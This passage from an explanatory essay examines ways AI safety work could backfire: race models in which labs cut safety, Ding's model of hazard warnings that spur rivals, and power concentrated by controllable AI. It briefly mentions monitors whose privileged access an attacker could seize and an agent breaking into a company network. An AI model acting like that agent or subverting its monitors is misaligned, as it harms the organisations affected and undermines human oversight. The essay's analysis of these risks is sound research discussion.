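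For example, take two companies that each have a safety level of 0.9 and an even chance of winning. One of them can raise its chance to 60 per cent by cutting its safety to 0.8. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins, and the cut lowers its expected payoff from 0.90 to 0.84. If *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and the cut raises its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.48. The cut raises the payoff whenever *e* is above two thirds. The other company has the same incentive. If both cut their safety, their chances of winning are even again, and when *e* is 1 each company's expected payoff falls to 0.40, less than the 0.45 it started with.

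In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also considered their opponent's earlier choices. This result fits Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, but it is weak evidence about executives because a laboratory game has much lower stakes than an AI company's decisions.

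*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their spending between safety and performance. It concludes that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors. A donor who supports a slightly more careful company may therefore mostly be speeding up the AI race.

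Lower risk could also make a race last longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that share the danger of a disaster. When the risk is low, the firms can go on racing forever, but a high enough risk rules out racing. If real companies behaved this way, safety work that reduced a frightening risk to a tolerable one could lead them to restart a race they had stopped out of fear. The brief pauses of 2026 give this only limited support, because the companies went on competing.

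### Warnings that speed up a rival

A safety measure can increase danger in one way and still reduce it overall. Ding (2026) shows this in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, which models a public warning as a game between two laboratories. One such warning came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders could begin to fix them, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had built a model able to find them.

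One laboratory has verified evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Its rival then decides whether to speed up, and does so only if it thinks the first laboratory is probably far enough ahead to be worth chasing. Laboratories with a large lead have the most to lose from a chase, so they withhold evidence more often, and the rival takes this into account.

Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, and a rival will speed up only if the chance that it faces an advanced one is at least 50 per cent. A warning is worth 4 to the laboratory that gives it, and the cost of preparing one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 and any other laboratory loses 2. In Ding's equilibrium, advanced laboratories publish warnings about 10 per cent of their findings, the others publish warnings about 15 per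 cent, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

If a government adds a reward of 2 for each warning, the publication rates rise to 15 and 22.5 per cent. But the rival now speeds up after 75 per cent of warnings, and the share of hazard findings that lead to a chase rises from 6 to 13.5 per cent. An official who counted only the warnings would think the reward had succeeded, because that count leaves out the chases.

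More encouragingly, Ding also proves that if a laboratory's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings always reduce the expected risk of an accident. This is because the laboratory would keep quiet if it expected a chase to add more risk than the defenders removed. The guarantee fails when publishing brings outside rewards, because a laboratory may then publish for the money. It might also fail when a company gives warnings for publicity, as Altman suggested of the Mythos announcement when he called it "fear-based marketing". Like the climber argument, Ding's model can't show how large these effects are in practice.

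### Who controls a controllable AI

Even safety work that succeeds could cause harm, because controllable AI gives more power to whoever controls it. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. An AI workforce that reliably obeyed its owners would remove that obstacle. In an October 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, the podcast host Rob Wiblin raised the possibility that a small group might use successful alignment research to seize power. Karnofsky said he worries both about AI taking over the world and about "the wrong humans" doing so, and that reducing one danger can increase the other.

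Policy involves a similar trade-off. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the same podcast in November that some people who fear extinction want fewer AI companies, because a few companies can coordinate more easily and are easier for governments to regulate. But if this prevents a catastrophe, a very small number of people will have an extremely powerful technology. Toner said that such concentrations of power have usually turned out badly for everyone else.

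Whether the trade is worth making depends on how likely each danger is, so people who agree about everything else can still regard each other's policy as reckless. Wiblin noted that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a policy would halve that risk but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50 per cent will think the policy reduces the total risk by 20 points, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent will think the policy adds almost 5 points.

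Developers could reduce this danger by using the same alignment techniques to train models to refuse to help anyone, including the developers, take power illegally. This would protect the public only if outsiders could check that the developers had not left themselves an exception.

Karnofsky also mentioned the stranger possibility that AI systems might turn out to be wiser and kinder than people, in which case alignment would keep the less sophisticated minds in charge forever. Few safety researchers would act on this, but it shows how much a judgement about the whole field depends on what kind of future someone considers good.

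### Can anyone add up the effects?

The June 2026 list of ways safety work could backfire includes many of these concerns, along with capability spillovers and false reassurance. It also includes the risks that activists turn people against the cause, that governance work makes conflict between great powers more likely, and that the field loses some integrity as it becomes larger and more professional. A commenter added that safety tools can create new weaknesses. A monitoring system needs privileged access to the models it watches, so an attacker who takes over the monitor gets that access too.

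The author puts about 60 per cent on safety work having been net positive so far, and says that new arguments would easily change this figure. It is one person's guess about the past, and it doesn't account for the size of the effects, which matters as much as their direction. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the field does 1 unit of good and a 40 per cent chance that it does 2 units of harm, the expected effect is 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. Someone could therefore think that safety work is probably helping and still expect it to do harm on average.

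Karnofsky thinks safety work is worth doing, but he has doubts about even the most promising projects. A new alignment method might draw researchers away from a better one and then fail. Nearly everything that affects AI policy makes power more or less centralized, and either could turn out to be a mistake. Giving a government more options is also risky, because nobody knows who will be in office when it uses them. A safety researcher could even do harm by annoying an important person at the wrong moment.

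DiGiovanni goes further, doubting that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to say whether a given attempt to reduce existential risk is positive or negative in expectation, except by making an arbitrary choice. Suppose a project will do either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm. A 60 per cent chance of good gives an expected benefit of 0.2. But if the evidence supports any probability between 40 and 70 per cent equally well, the expected effect could be anything from −0.2 to +0.4, and choosing the middle of the range would only hide the problem. He adds that people should allow for effects, good and bad, that nobody has thought of yet.

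Doing nothing has unknown effects too. If safety researchers had stayed away from AI, other people would have built it with other methods, and nobody can trace all the consequences of that either. The doubts about safety work therefore don't show that the field should stop. But the uncertainty about doing nothing doesn't restore confidence in safety work, because it only means that nobody can evaluate the alternative either.

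People who accept these doubts still have to decide what to do. They could give more weight to effects they can observe, such as whether a monitoring tool catches an agent breaking into a company's network, and less to guesses about races and future governments. DiGiovanni could object that being hard to see doesn't make the distant effects smaller. A safety researcher who resigned over these doubts would face the same difficulty, since she couldn't tell whether her replacement, or an unfilled position, would make things better or worse.
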